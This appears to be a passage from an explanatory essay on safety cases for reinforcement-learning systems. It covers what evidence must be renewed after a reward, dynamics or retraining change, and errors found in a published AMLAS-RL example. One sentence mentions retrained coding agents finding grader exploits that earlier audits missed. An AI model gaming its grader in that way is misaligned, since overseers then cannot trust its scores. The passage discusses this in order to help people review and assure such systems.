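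New evidence about the environment can also overturn results about the policy. If engineers measure the real chance of a slip along the drop and correct the cart's simulator, the edge route fails its safety check. Retraining produces a policy that takes the detour, but the engineers may not have compared the simulator with the real floor there. They need real runs on the detour too, and any new discrepancy could require them to retrain the policy again.

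*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, though it did not involve reinforcement learning. Researchers used both simulation and physical equipment to test a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris. Hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

The reward also connects the two analyses. Imrie and colleagues note that the reward chosen in Stage 4 affects which states the policy explores, and therefore the data requirements set in Stage 3. Coding agents have the same problem, although no useful value of e exists for them. Repairing a grader changes what training rewards, and the retrained model may find exploits that earlier grader audits missed.

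| Change | Evidence to renew about the environment | Evidence to renew about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| New reward or grader | Tests of the reward code and a new search for shortcuts | Scores that used the old reward; after retraining, all proofs and tests |
| New dynamics | Code tests and comparisons with real runs | Closed-loop proofs, failure searches and failure rates, even if the policy is unchanged |
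| Retraining | Paired trials in newly visited states, or grader audits against the new policy | All proofs and tests of the old policy |
| New place of use | Sensor errors, starting states, disturbances and paired trials | Closed-loop results, and proofs about single decisions if the possible inputs have changed |

Some evidence can be reused after the policy or environment changes. Open-loop proofs, such as a proof that the gearbox never shifts down in first gear, hold under new dynamics. A failure probability calculated for every possible policy remains valid after retraining, as long as the environment model still applies. Engineers can reuse such results only if they have recorded which versions of the policy and environment each one covers.

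### Arguments built on weak evidence

Developers can write a persuasive safety case around weak evidence. They usually choose the evidence themselves and have an interest in approval. This matters more as regulators rely more on safety cases. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) describe the UN drafts as relying more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

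Even careful authors can make mistakes in a safety argument. Two formulas in the AMLAS-RL example swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The printed reward formula also subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The reported results suggest that the code was correct, but a reviewer would have to inspect it to confirm this.

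Defenders of safety cases can reply that readers can find these errors because the safety case states its requirements, formulas and results. Readers can also see that it uses an average to support a limit on every mission. A statement that the vehicle had passed its tests would have hidden both problems. Developers can also tune a policy to pass fixed tests.

This reply works only if reviewers have the access and authority to challenge the evidence. In the AMLAS-RL example, the separate team found a problem that the developers' tests had missed. Under the UN's draft global regulation, authorities could require demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

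Reviewers can also ask what result would have led the developers to withdraw each claim. An average above 20 steps would have led them to withdraw the claim that the vehicle would avoid unsafe zones. No result could have led them to withdraw the claim that Safety-Gymnasium matched the vehicle perfectly, because the example included no real vehicle to measure. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.
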